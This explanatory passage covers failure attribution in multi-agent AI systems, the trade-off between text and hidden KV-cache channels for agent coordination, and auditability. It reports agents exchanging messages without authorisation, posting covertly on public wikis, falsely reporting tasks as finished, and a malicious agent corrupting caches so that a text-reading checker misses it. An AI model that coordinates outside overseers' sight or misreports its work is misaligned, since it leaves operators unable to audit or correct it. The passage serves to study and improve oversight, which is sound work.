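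If the van kept a steady speed, it was 120 metres, or 8 seconds, away when the truck answered "Clear". A car that needs 6 seconds to overtake could have gone immediately and finished with 2 seconds to spare. The answer was reasonable when the truck gave it, but the car then waited for the cyclist. By the time the car announced that it was overtaking, the van was 3.5 seconds away. The truck knew from message 3 that the car would go later, but did not mention that its answer would expire.

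Message 4 shows that the truck sent a warning, but it does not explain why the car pulled out anyway. The warning may have arrived after the car's model had decided. The model may have received the warning in time but taken "hold" to mean that it should keep to its plan. Or it may have understood the warning and still produced the wrong command, as CoopReflect's untrained agents did.

Each explanation calls for a different repair. A copy of the model's input when it decided would show whether the warning was there. If it was, the investigator could rerun the model with "stop" in place of "hold" to see whether the wording changed the decision. The car's written reasoning might also help, if the car kept it and it accurately reflected how the model decided.

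Even the recorded order of the messages depends on the vehicles' clocks. If each vehicle stamps its own messages and the car's clock is 0.6 seconds fast, the car sent message 5 at 4.9 seconds by the truck's clock, before the truck sent its warning. Recording when messages are sent and when they arrive, in both directions, would help the investigator estimate the difference between the clocks. The investigator needs data from the car to find out whether it braked after message 6.

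### Which agent was responsible

The investigator may establish everything that happened and still have to decide which vehicle was at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by what would have happened without it. Let $\tau$ be the sequence of actions in a run, with $Z(\tau)=1$ if the run fails and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeds. The auditor replaces a mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$ with a correct action and adjusts the later actions to fit, which gives a new sequence $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake was decisive if

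$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. An investigator of the collision might consider the lack of a time limit in message 2 a mistake. If the truck had written "Clear if you go now", the car would probably have asked again after the cyclist passed, and the collision would not have happened. By this definition, the truck was responsible.

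Chen and colleagues apply a different rule. If a later agent is supposed to catch an earlier mistake and misses it, they attribute the failure to the later agent, because the system could still have recovered until then. Suppose the warning reached the car in time and the car was supposed to check for new warnings before pulling out. The decisive error would then be the car's, at message 5. Two investigators who agree on the facts can therefore blame different vehicles if they use different rules.

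### How often readers find the cause

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models can find decisive errors. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours, about 27 minutes per log, labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled these by discussion.

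The models read each log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly splitting it and choosing the half that contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. In logs from the benchmark's one hand-built system, the best method found the right step about 9 per cent of the time.

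Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step. Each agent may act many times, so a reader can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). With only two vehicles in a log, a random guess would name the right one half the time.

Part of the difficulty came from incomplete logs. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause of failure in at least 21 per cent of its cases. In their own benchmark, which has complete logs, the best program averaged 67 per cent accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 33 per cent in identifying the responsible step. It could also rerun the system from a suspected step to test its conclusion, which added about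 three points to its step accuracy. These programs had the correct answer to the original task, and without it the best averages fell to 61 and 28 per cent.

The human labels are uncertain too. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

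Specialised methods have since beaten the 2025 step scores on Who&When. Zhu (2026) reports in *StepFinder* that a lightweight system found the right step more often than LLM-based methods and took 79 per cent less time than the fastest of them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy among the methods it compares on both parts of the benchmark. All of those methods were still much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

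Readers can also classify failures without locating them. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the MAST taxonomy (Cemri et al., 2025) assigns failure types to complete logs. Developers could use such a taxonomy to see which failures are common, but an accident investigator needs to know where a particular failure began.

### High scores without an investigation

Programs can score much higher on some newer benchmarks, but they can do so without comparing one step with another. To build Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, its creators injected an error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only those that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives stronger evidence of the cause than an expert's judgement, but an injected error may also be easier to recognise than a natural one.

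Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these logs from an agent playing a text game. A simple classifier that scored the words of each step separately found the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1 found 59 per cent of the errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 found 57 per cent, although both read the whole log.

Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's own labels scored between 99.7 and 100 per cent. In almost all of the benchmark's logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error, and the models had learned to rely on this. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9. An auditor who chose a model by its original benchmark score would therefore have picked one that does much worse when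 agents keep writing out their reasoning after a mistake.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with natural failures. The table shows how often four readers named the right step:

| Reader | Injected errors | Natural failures | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier that sees the words of one step | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier that uses a language model's internal states | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
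| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The second classifier has the highest overall score, but the two language models are much better at natural failures, the kind an accident investigator would encounter. The test included only 55 natural failures, and they came from a different mix of tasks than the injected errors, so the difference between the columns may partly reflect the tasks.

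The scoring method can also hide how poorly a model reads the record. A third benchmark, Aegis, tests whether a model can identify which agents in a conversation were at fault, and gives partial credit. A program that blamed every agent scored 49.2 per cent, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0. When Xu and Gao counted only answers that named exactly the right agents, the program scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7.

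### Reading 63,000 messages

The experts who labelled Who&When could read each log themselves. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files without authorisation, far more than a small group of investigators could read. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what it took to analyse them. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI. Their material included about 63,000 messages and roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

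At 20 seconds per message, one person would need 350 hours, or ten 35-hour weeks, to read the messages once. The investigators found messages difficult to interpret without extensive surrounding context. If finding that context raised the time to two minutes per message, the total would be 2,100 hours, and the person would still not have read the transcripts in full.

They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI provided for free. The agents searched for patterns and selected a few excerpts for people to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings.

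Wijk and colleagues call these agents "often-unreliable". The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. The investigators did not notice it lying to them but could not rule it out. They think that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

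The investigators checked how complete their material was by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the message activity. Other auditors who traced every message in a random sample of 100 could be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 3 per cent of all the messages were untraceable. Matching messages to actions took extra work because the transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times.

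### Public posts without the reasoning

Outsiders auditing how AI agents work together may have only the messages the agents wrote to one another. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites, mostly on an old German wiki, and published their analysis on collusion.wiki in September 2026 as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Fortune (2026) describes them as independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective.

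The agents posted under over 3,700 names they had chosen themselves, so the analysts had no reliable record of who had sent each post. Many names included a date, but each agent had apparently received a different random date, so these did not show when it was running. The analysts relied on the website's records instead. They used its edit history to reconstruct deleted pages, although a few were lost because the site did not save very short edits. They also found that 98.5 per cent of about 17,000 edits came from network addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI uses. From this and other evidence, they concluded that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI has since acknowledged the wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

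The analysts could work out from the posts what information the agents shared and how their exchanges developed. They could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or an evaluation. They expected the agents' private reasoning, which only OpenAI had, to provide much more evidence about motives and strategy.

Volunteers have since looked for similar posts elsewhere. Axios reports that by 10 September they claimed to have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of this had not been independently confirmed. On most of the newly found sites, they could read the agents' messages but had no record of who was running the agents.

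## The costs of natural language and the channels that replace it

Auditors can read how agents coordinated only if the agents wrote something down, and writing takes time. Suppose the truck's model generates 50 tokens a second and its warning is 60 tokens long. Writing the warning takes 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres a second travels 24 metres. The text is only about 300 bytes, so a radio link of 10 megabits a second transmits it in about a quarter of a millisecond. With most of the channels that researchers propose instead, messages are quicker to produce but larger to send.

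### Time, reading, lost detail and ambiguity

A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, but it reads much faster because it can process all the tokens of an incoming message in parallel. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text, estimates that the receiver does about as much computation to read a message as the sender did to write it. Reading therefore roughly doubles the total computation but increases the delay by much less.

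Reading becomes a burden as teams grow. If six vehicles each send a 60-token message in each of three rounds, every model has 1,080 tokens of conversation in its prompt by the end. Writing the messages takes 3.6 seconds in total if the vehicles write at the same time, and 21.6 seconds if they take turns.

Writing the message often takes less time than the reasoning before it. If the truck's model writes 400 tokens of reasoning before its 60-token warning, it needs 9.2 seconds, and a faster channel for the warning alone would save only 1.2 seconds. CoopReflect kept the delay under half a second while still using text by using a small model that skipped the written reasoning.

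Text also loses detail. The truck's model may have weighed the chance that the van will turn off, but none of that reaches the car if the truck sends "Hold". Liu compares a single token, which can carry at most 15 to 17 bits, with the numbers inside the model at that point, which have room for over 40,000. This comparison overstates the loss, because a message has many tokens and the numbers may hold much less useful information than they have room for. For example, the van's distance (up to 250 metres, to the nearest metre) and speed (up to 50 metres per second, to the nearest metre per second) together take fewer than 14 bits.

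A message can also be ambiguous, so that the receiver gets the detail but interprets it differently than the sender intended, as with "yield" in the motorway merge. A longer message can restore lost detail and remove ambiguity, but it takes longer to write.

### Does human language suit agents badly?

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that these costs have a common cause. Language models compute with long lists of numbers, and they consider a language designed for human minds structurally unsuited to passing those numbers between machines. Their argument is theoretical and draws on other people's experiments, many of which used the 2023 agent systems AutoGPT and AgentVerse.

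They describe writing a message as a function $f$ that turns an internal state $h$ into text. Many different states produce the same text, so the receiver can only reconstruct an approximation $\hat{h}$. They add up the resulting errors over $T$ rounds and all agents $j$:

$$L_{\text{cascade}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{j}\left[\left\lVert h_t^{(j)} - \hat{h}_t^{(j)} \right\rVert^2\right]$$

They conclude that this loss can never reach zero with ordinary text, and that agents which rely on it will drift apart.

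Many states lead to the same sentence, but this harms coordination only if those states call for different actions. The truck's model is in slightly different states when the van is 60 and 61 metres away, and "Hold" is the right message in both cases. The formula counts every difference between the two agents' states as an error, even when the receiver is better off without the missing detail.

The formula also does not show that misunderstanding gets worse over time, which would have to be tested in experiments. It adds up squares, which are never negative, so the total rises with each round even if the agents understand each other equally well throughout. If every round adds 0.1, the total after ten rounds is 1.0, but the tenth message is as accurate as the first.

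Zhou and colleagues also point out that words are not tied to actions. Agents sometimes report finishing tasks they never carried out. The same failure could occur with numerical states, because an agent could transmit one that represents an unfinished task as finished. Either kind of report has to be checked against the environment, as RoCo's software checks whether a robot arm can reach an object.

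Zhou and colleagues' last premise is that training language models to predict the next token in a stream of text is "context-free" and poorly suited to keeping track of who has which role. Yet their own formula for this training, $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, makes each token depend on everything before it, including any label that identifies the speaker. Models do confuse roles, which shows that they use the labels imperfectly but not that such training cannot teach roles. Changing the channel alone would not fix this problem either, so Zhou and colleagues also want a new kind of model that would bind each agent's state to a role, send messages as arrays of numbers, keep the agents' states aligned, and separate planning from coordination.

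### Passing a message down a chain

If errors build up, they should show when each agent in a chain rewrites the message it receives. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested this with short briefs about software, incident response and logistics, each containing twelve invented facts, such as a deadline or the name of the person responsible. An agent rewrote the brief, a second agent rewrote that version without seeing the original, and so on for six hops. A language model then answered twelve questions from the final message alone, and a program checked its answers against the original facts.

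Zeng compared five formats and two models, one strong and one weak. The strong model was DeepSeek-v4-flash, which also answered the questions in every test. The weak model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

| Format | Strong model: facts correct after six hops | Weak model: percentage points lost between hops 1 and 6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every detail | 100.0% | 14.5 |
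| Free prose | 99.8% | 21.8 |
| JSON, with six fixed fields | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Subject, predicate and object on each line | 98.5% | 20.7 |
| Name and value on each line | 97.7% | 14.2 |

The strong model lost almost no facts, and it lost them mostly when the first agent converted the brief to the new format. The weak model lost facts at every hop. So the accumulation of losses that Zhou and colleagues predict depends on how capable the agents are.

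JSON, a standard data format, preserved facts best once they were in it, but only 80 per cent survived the weak model's first conversion to JSON, compared with 96 per cent for prose with the instruction. After six hops, 82 per cent had survived in prose and 75 per cent in JSON, although the difference could be due to chance. The strong model's messages were also shorter in prose, averaging 143 tokens against 194 in JSON, and it used about four times as many hidden reasoning tokens to write the JSON.

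Reliable copying can also preserve mistakes. In a test with the weak model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a false one after the third hop. The false name was still there after the sixth hop in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format. The other eleven facts showed no detectable damage. The agents could not spot the mistake because nothing else in the brief contradicted it.

These agents were told to pass on everything and had no deadline. On a road, six hops at 1.2 seconds each would take 7.2 seconds. A van moving at 15 metres a second would travel 108 metres in that time, so the message "Van 60 metres away" would arrive after the van had gone past, even if it was copied perfectly.

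### How one model continues from another's memory

In latent communication, agents exchange information without writing text. A language model has a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. For each token, a layer also computes a key and a value, two more lists that the model uses to draw on that token when it processes later ones. The model stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

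When the model processes a new token, each layer computes a query $q$ and compares it with all the stored keys $K$:

$$\text{output} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and the layer takes the weighted average of the values $V$. If the truck's model is computing what to do about the opposite lane, the entries for "van" may get a weight of 0.7 and those for "tree" a weight near 0.

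*Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang et al., 2026) describes how one agent can hand this cache to another. Agent A fills its cache by processing its prompt and its own output, and agent B fills a second cache by processing its own instructions. Software then joins the two caches at every layer and renumbers A's entries, because keys contain a token's position. If B's instructions occupy positions 1 to 100, A's first entry moves to 101. When B writes, its layers use A's entries as if B had read A's text.

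This works because both agents run the same model. Two different models may have different numbers of layers, and even if the sizes match, the same numbers may represent different things in each model. The same mismatch can make vehicles that share features fail silently. Jin and colleagues therefore used identical models throughout. They report that their teams used about a quarter to a third as many tokens as text-based teams and finished three to four times faster.

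They also found that irrelevant material did less harm when agents shared caches instead of text. One agent received another's correct working for a maths problem, mixed with sentences from other problems. With 25 such sentences, it solved 77 per cent of the problems from a cache but 40 per cent from text. This result is puzzling, because their method relies on a model responding to a cache in roughly the same way as to the text behind it. If it does, something other than the medium must have differed between the two conditions.

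### LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache

The agents in LatentMAS do not write down their reasoning, even for themselves. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the system with a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver in a chain. The planner processes the question, then feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Each step adds an entry to the planner's cache. The critic receives the whole cache, adds its own entries and passes everything on. Only the solver writes text, so a person can read the answer but not the plan, the criticism or the revision.

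LatentMAS requires every agent to run the same model. Cache-to-Cache connects different models through a projector, a small network that learns to convert one model's cache into a form another can use. One released projector, for example, converts from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. If each pair of models needed a separate projector in each direction, ten models would need 90.

Caches are also large. In a model with 36 layers, each storing 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value at two bytes per number, one token takes up about 147 kilobytes. The truck's 60-token warning would take up almost 9 megabytes as a cache, compared with 300 bytes as text.

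Zhang and colleagues reduced this by sending the cache of only one layer. They chose the layer that, when sent alone, left the receiver's internal states closest to those produced by sending every layer. This cut the data sent by a factor of 28 to 36 and made the teams up to three times faster than when they sent every layer. Accuracy was up to 23.3 percentage points higher than with the other latent methods and comparable to that of text-based teams. Zhang and colleagues suggest that leaving out most of the cache helped the receiver focus. That counts against the premise that agents coordinate best when they reproduce each other's states in full.

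### Sharing caches between cars

Chen, Wu and Lee (2026) applied latent communication to driving in *LACO*. They first tried sending complete caches between two simulated cars, which produced a failure they call agent identity confusion. A car would brake for a hazard that only the other car could see, even though its own lane was clear. A sentence such as "I am braking for a pedestrian in my lane" identifies whose lane it is. With the joined caches, the receiving car's model gave too much weight to the other car's states and failed to distinguish the other car's lane from its own.

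Chen and colleagues traced the problem to the deeper layers, where a model's view of the scene is mixed with its decision about what to do. In LACO, each car runs ten steps of reasoning without words, then selects the 30 per cent of input tokens that this reasoning drew on most. It sends the entries for those tokens and for the reasoning itself, but only from the first tenth of the layers. The receiving car uses them in those layers and relies on its own states in the rest. With the driving model ORION, sharing all the layers lowered one car's driving score from 35.5 to 32.5 and the other's from 32.7 to 27.6.

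The tests used the CARLA simulator and a set-up based on LangCoop. The table compares text with LACO's caches for three driving models. Sending times are calculated for a link of 10 megabits a second, and scores are for the second car.

| Driving model | Medium | Reported delay | Data sent | Sending time at 10 Mbit/s | Driving score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ORION, 7 billion parameters | Text | 7.80 s | 2.3 KB | 0.002 s | 27.2 |
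| ORION | Cache | 0.43 s | 4,881 KB | 3.9 s | 32.7 |
| LMDrive with LLaVA, 7 billion | Text | 8.02 s | 2.5 KB | 0.002 s | 24.5 |
| LMDrive with LLaVA | Cache | 0.22 s | 179 KB | 0.14 s | 30.1 |
| SimLingo, 0.5 billion | Text | 1.30 s | 1.8 KB | 0.001 s | 26.1 |
| SimLingo | Cache | 0.38 s | 103 KB | 0.08 s | 29.2 |

Chen and colleagues write that communicating in text takes more than 8 seconds with models of 7 billion parameters, although ORION took 7.8 seconds. They also claim that LACO is about 20 times faster than text, but the speedup is 18 times for ORION, about 40 times for LMDrive and only 3.4 times for the small SimLingo.

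The reported delays are supposed to include transmission time, but they cannot reflect a slow radio link. In the same tests, cars that shared images with ORION sent 8.2 megabytes in 0.08 seconds, which requires a link of about 800 megabits a second. On the slower link, ORION's cache would take about 4 seconds in all, still less than its text, and LMDrive's cache would take well under half a second.

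The caches also led to better driving than text in every comparison, though the tables give no error margins. However, most of the 8 seconds is due to how slowly large models write, and a smaller model can write the text. CoopReflect's small model took about as long per decision as LACO. The two systems drove in different scenarios, so their scores are not comparable, but the delays suggest that a readable channel can be fast if its messages come from a model trained for the purpose.

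*A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Dai, Xiang and Yang, 2026) analyses the same trade-off for wireless networks in general. Sending a cache is faster when computing is slow and the connection is fast, while sending text is faster when the connection is poor.

### Giving the receiver the wrong cache

A cache might improve a team's results simply by giving the receiver a well-formed memory to start from, so the improvement alone does not show that the receiver used the cache's content. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver the cache for a different question. That cache is just as well formed, so if the receiver does equally well with it, the content made no difference.

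In one set of tests, only the sender had the facts, which were four lines that each linked two made-up words. The receiver had to say which of four options belonged with a given word. The other set used questions from standard benchmarks, which the receiver could answer alone. The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. KVComm, a third system, sends a selection of layers.

| System | Questions | Right cache | Another question's cache |
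|---|---|---:|---:|
| LatentMAS | Facts only the sender has | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm | Facts only the sender has | 32% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache | Facts only the sender has | 23% | 23% |
| LatentMAS | School mathematics | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| LatentMAS | School science | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| LatentMAS | Medicine | 75.2% | 74.8% |

LatentMAS delivered the private facts perfectly. When the receiver was given the cache from a different question, it did worse than chance because it relied on the facts in that cache, and about 64 per cent of its answers matched them. On the standard benchmarks, which cache the receiver had made no detectable difference.

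LatentMAS reports an average gain of 2.8 per cent over a text-based version across nine benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues' statistical tests put the effect of having the right cache below 2.8 percentage points on all three kinds of question in the table. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, while using the wrong cache lowered it by 0.4. The receiver did better with a cache of some kind, but there was no sign that the cache had to contain the sender's thoughts about that question.

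Cache-to-Cache did no better than guessing in these tests. This result does not rule out gains on other tasks, because Cheng and colleagues tested only its published settings and one kind of private fact. To confirm that the receiver could do the task, they also gave it the facts as ordinary text, and it answered at least 99 per cent of the questions correctly. They do not treat this as a comparison between text and caches, because no agent had to write the text.

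The parked truck is like the sender with private facts, because it can see the van and the car cannot. Latent communication could therefore help there, provided that the channel carries the information about the van. When all the agents have the same information, much of the reported benefit may come from something other than the communication, in which case giving up a readable record would achieve little.

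### A hidden channel with a dishonest member

Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, compared text and caches in teams where each member had part of the evidence and a coordinator gave the answer. On 65 questions with a 4-billion-parameter model, the coordinator answered 15 exactly right from text (23.1 per cent) and 22 from caches (33.8 per cent), a difference that could be chance. On a set of 7,405 questions, the figures were 24.4 per cent for text and 45.0 per cent for caches, a much clearer difference.

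Caches had an advantage in this comparison because they covered each member's entire prompt, including its evidence, whereas with text the coordinator received only a short statement from each member. That advantage cannot fully explain the result, since a model given all the evidence in a single prompt got only 27.7 per cent of the 65 questions right.

The researchers estimated that the team would take 2.4 seconds with caches and 3.0 with text if its members worked in parallel. But the caches averaged 279 megabytes per question, which would take 2.2 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link, so agents on separate machines could lose that speed advantage.

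Brito and Baquero then made one member of each team malicious. When that member argued for a false answer, the share of correct answers fell by about nine percentage points, which again could be chance. When the attack corrupted the member's hidden states instead, the share fell to zero or almost zero. A checker that read the members' written statements missed this attack because the malicious member's statement could remain plausible. A test for unusually large numbers in the cache caught crude corruption, but not corruption designed to stay within the normal range.

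The most successful defence was a digital seal that links each cache to its sender, its statement and the question. It accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 that had been altered in transit. Like the protected logs that auditors use, the seal can show that nobody changed the contents after sealing, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest member that seals its own corrupted cache.

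### When the text is only a commentary

In Brito and Baquero's hybrid design, each member produces both a sentence and a cache. When the team uses caches, the coordinator answers from them, and the sentences are there for checking. A log of the sentences would still look like an ordinary conversation, even though they may have played no part in the coordination.

Dai and colleagues propose another hybrid, in which agents choose between sending text and sending caches according to the state of the network. The agents always generate the text, so both are available before sending. An operator could therefore keep a complete set of readable messages, including some that no other agent received. An investigator would also need a record of which medium each agent used for each message.

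Researchers can find out whether the text matters by changing the text and the cache separately. Suppose the truck sends the car both, and the tests give these results:

| Text | Cache | Chance that the car brakes |
|---|---|---:|
| "Van coming" | Van | 95% |
| "Clear" | Van | 94% |
| "Van coming" | No van | 6% |
| "Clear" | No van | 5% |

Changing the text alters the car's behaviour by one percentage point, while changing the cache alters it by 89 points. In normal traffic, the text and the cache would agree, so the log would seem to explain every stop. The text is accurate and easy to read, but the car acts almost entirely on the cache. If training later changed what the truck put in the cache, the text could stay the same.

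The same could happen if designers add sentences to an existing latent system to make it more transparent. Zhou and colleagues accept that natural language has "irreplaceable advantages" for people who monitor and debug agents. They ask how to keep it as an interface for humans, but want to isolate that interface so that it cannot affect how the agents coordinate. Isolation would prevent pressure for readable messages from making the agents less effective, but it would also guarantee that the sentences never cause an agent's actions. Zhou and colleagues therefore want explanations that software can derive from the internal states and convert back into them, which remains an open problem.

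### Keeping agents on readable channels

Liu's survey proposes that agents use natural language where people need to oversee them, where different organisations have to work together, and for final answers and justifications. It suggests latent communication for intermediate exchanges that no user needs to see, if the agents are closely linked, have compatible models and are short of time.

The argument for this division is that it limits the overhead of text to exchanges where someone benefits from it. Nobody reads every exchange between a planner and a critic that solve maths problems, and a person can check the answer. But nobody knows in advance which intermediate exchanges an investigator will need. The truck's warning is a candidate for a latent channel under Liu's conditions, because it is an intermediate exchange between machines under time pressure, but it is also the first thing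 an investigator would look for after a collision.

A stricter rule would allow agents to receive only logged text from one another. One agent's messages could then influence another only through that text, so it could not be mere commentary. An auditor could check compliance by inspecting each agent's complete input. The text could still be false, drift from its usual meaning or contain a private code, so the rule would keep the evidence available without guaranteeing that people understand it.

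The rule would mainly disadvantage teams whose members have different information and little time, the conditions in which the results from LACO and from Brito and Baquero most favour caches. A weaker rule, requiring only that a sentence accompany every cache, would take almost as much time to follow, since the agents would still have to write. It would also permit sentences that have no effect.

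For now, commercial practice gives text some protection from being replaced. Zeng notes that agents from different suppliers usually cannot access each other's internal states, so text is the only interface a designer can specify. This protection is weakest within a single company, which can run the same model in all its vehicles and connect their caches without anyone else's agreement. Storing those caches for investigators would take far more space than storing text. At the size Brito and Baquero measured, 1,000 exchanges would fill 279 gigabytes, and investigators would still need the original model to interpret them.
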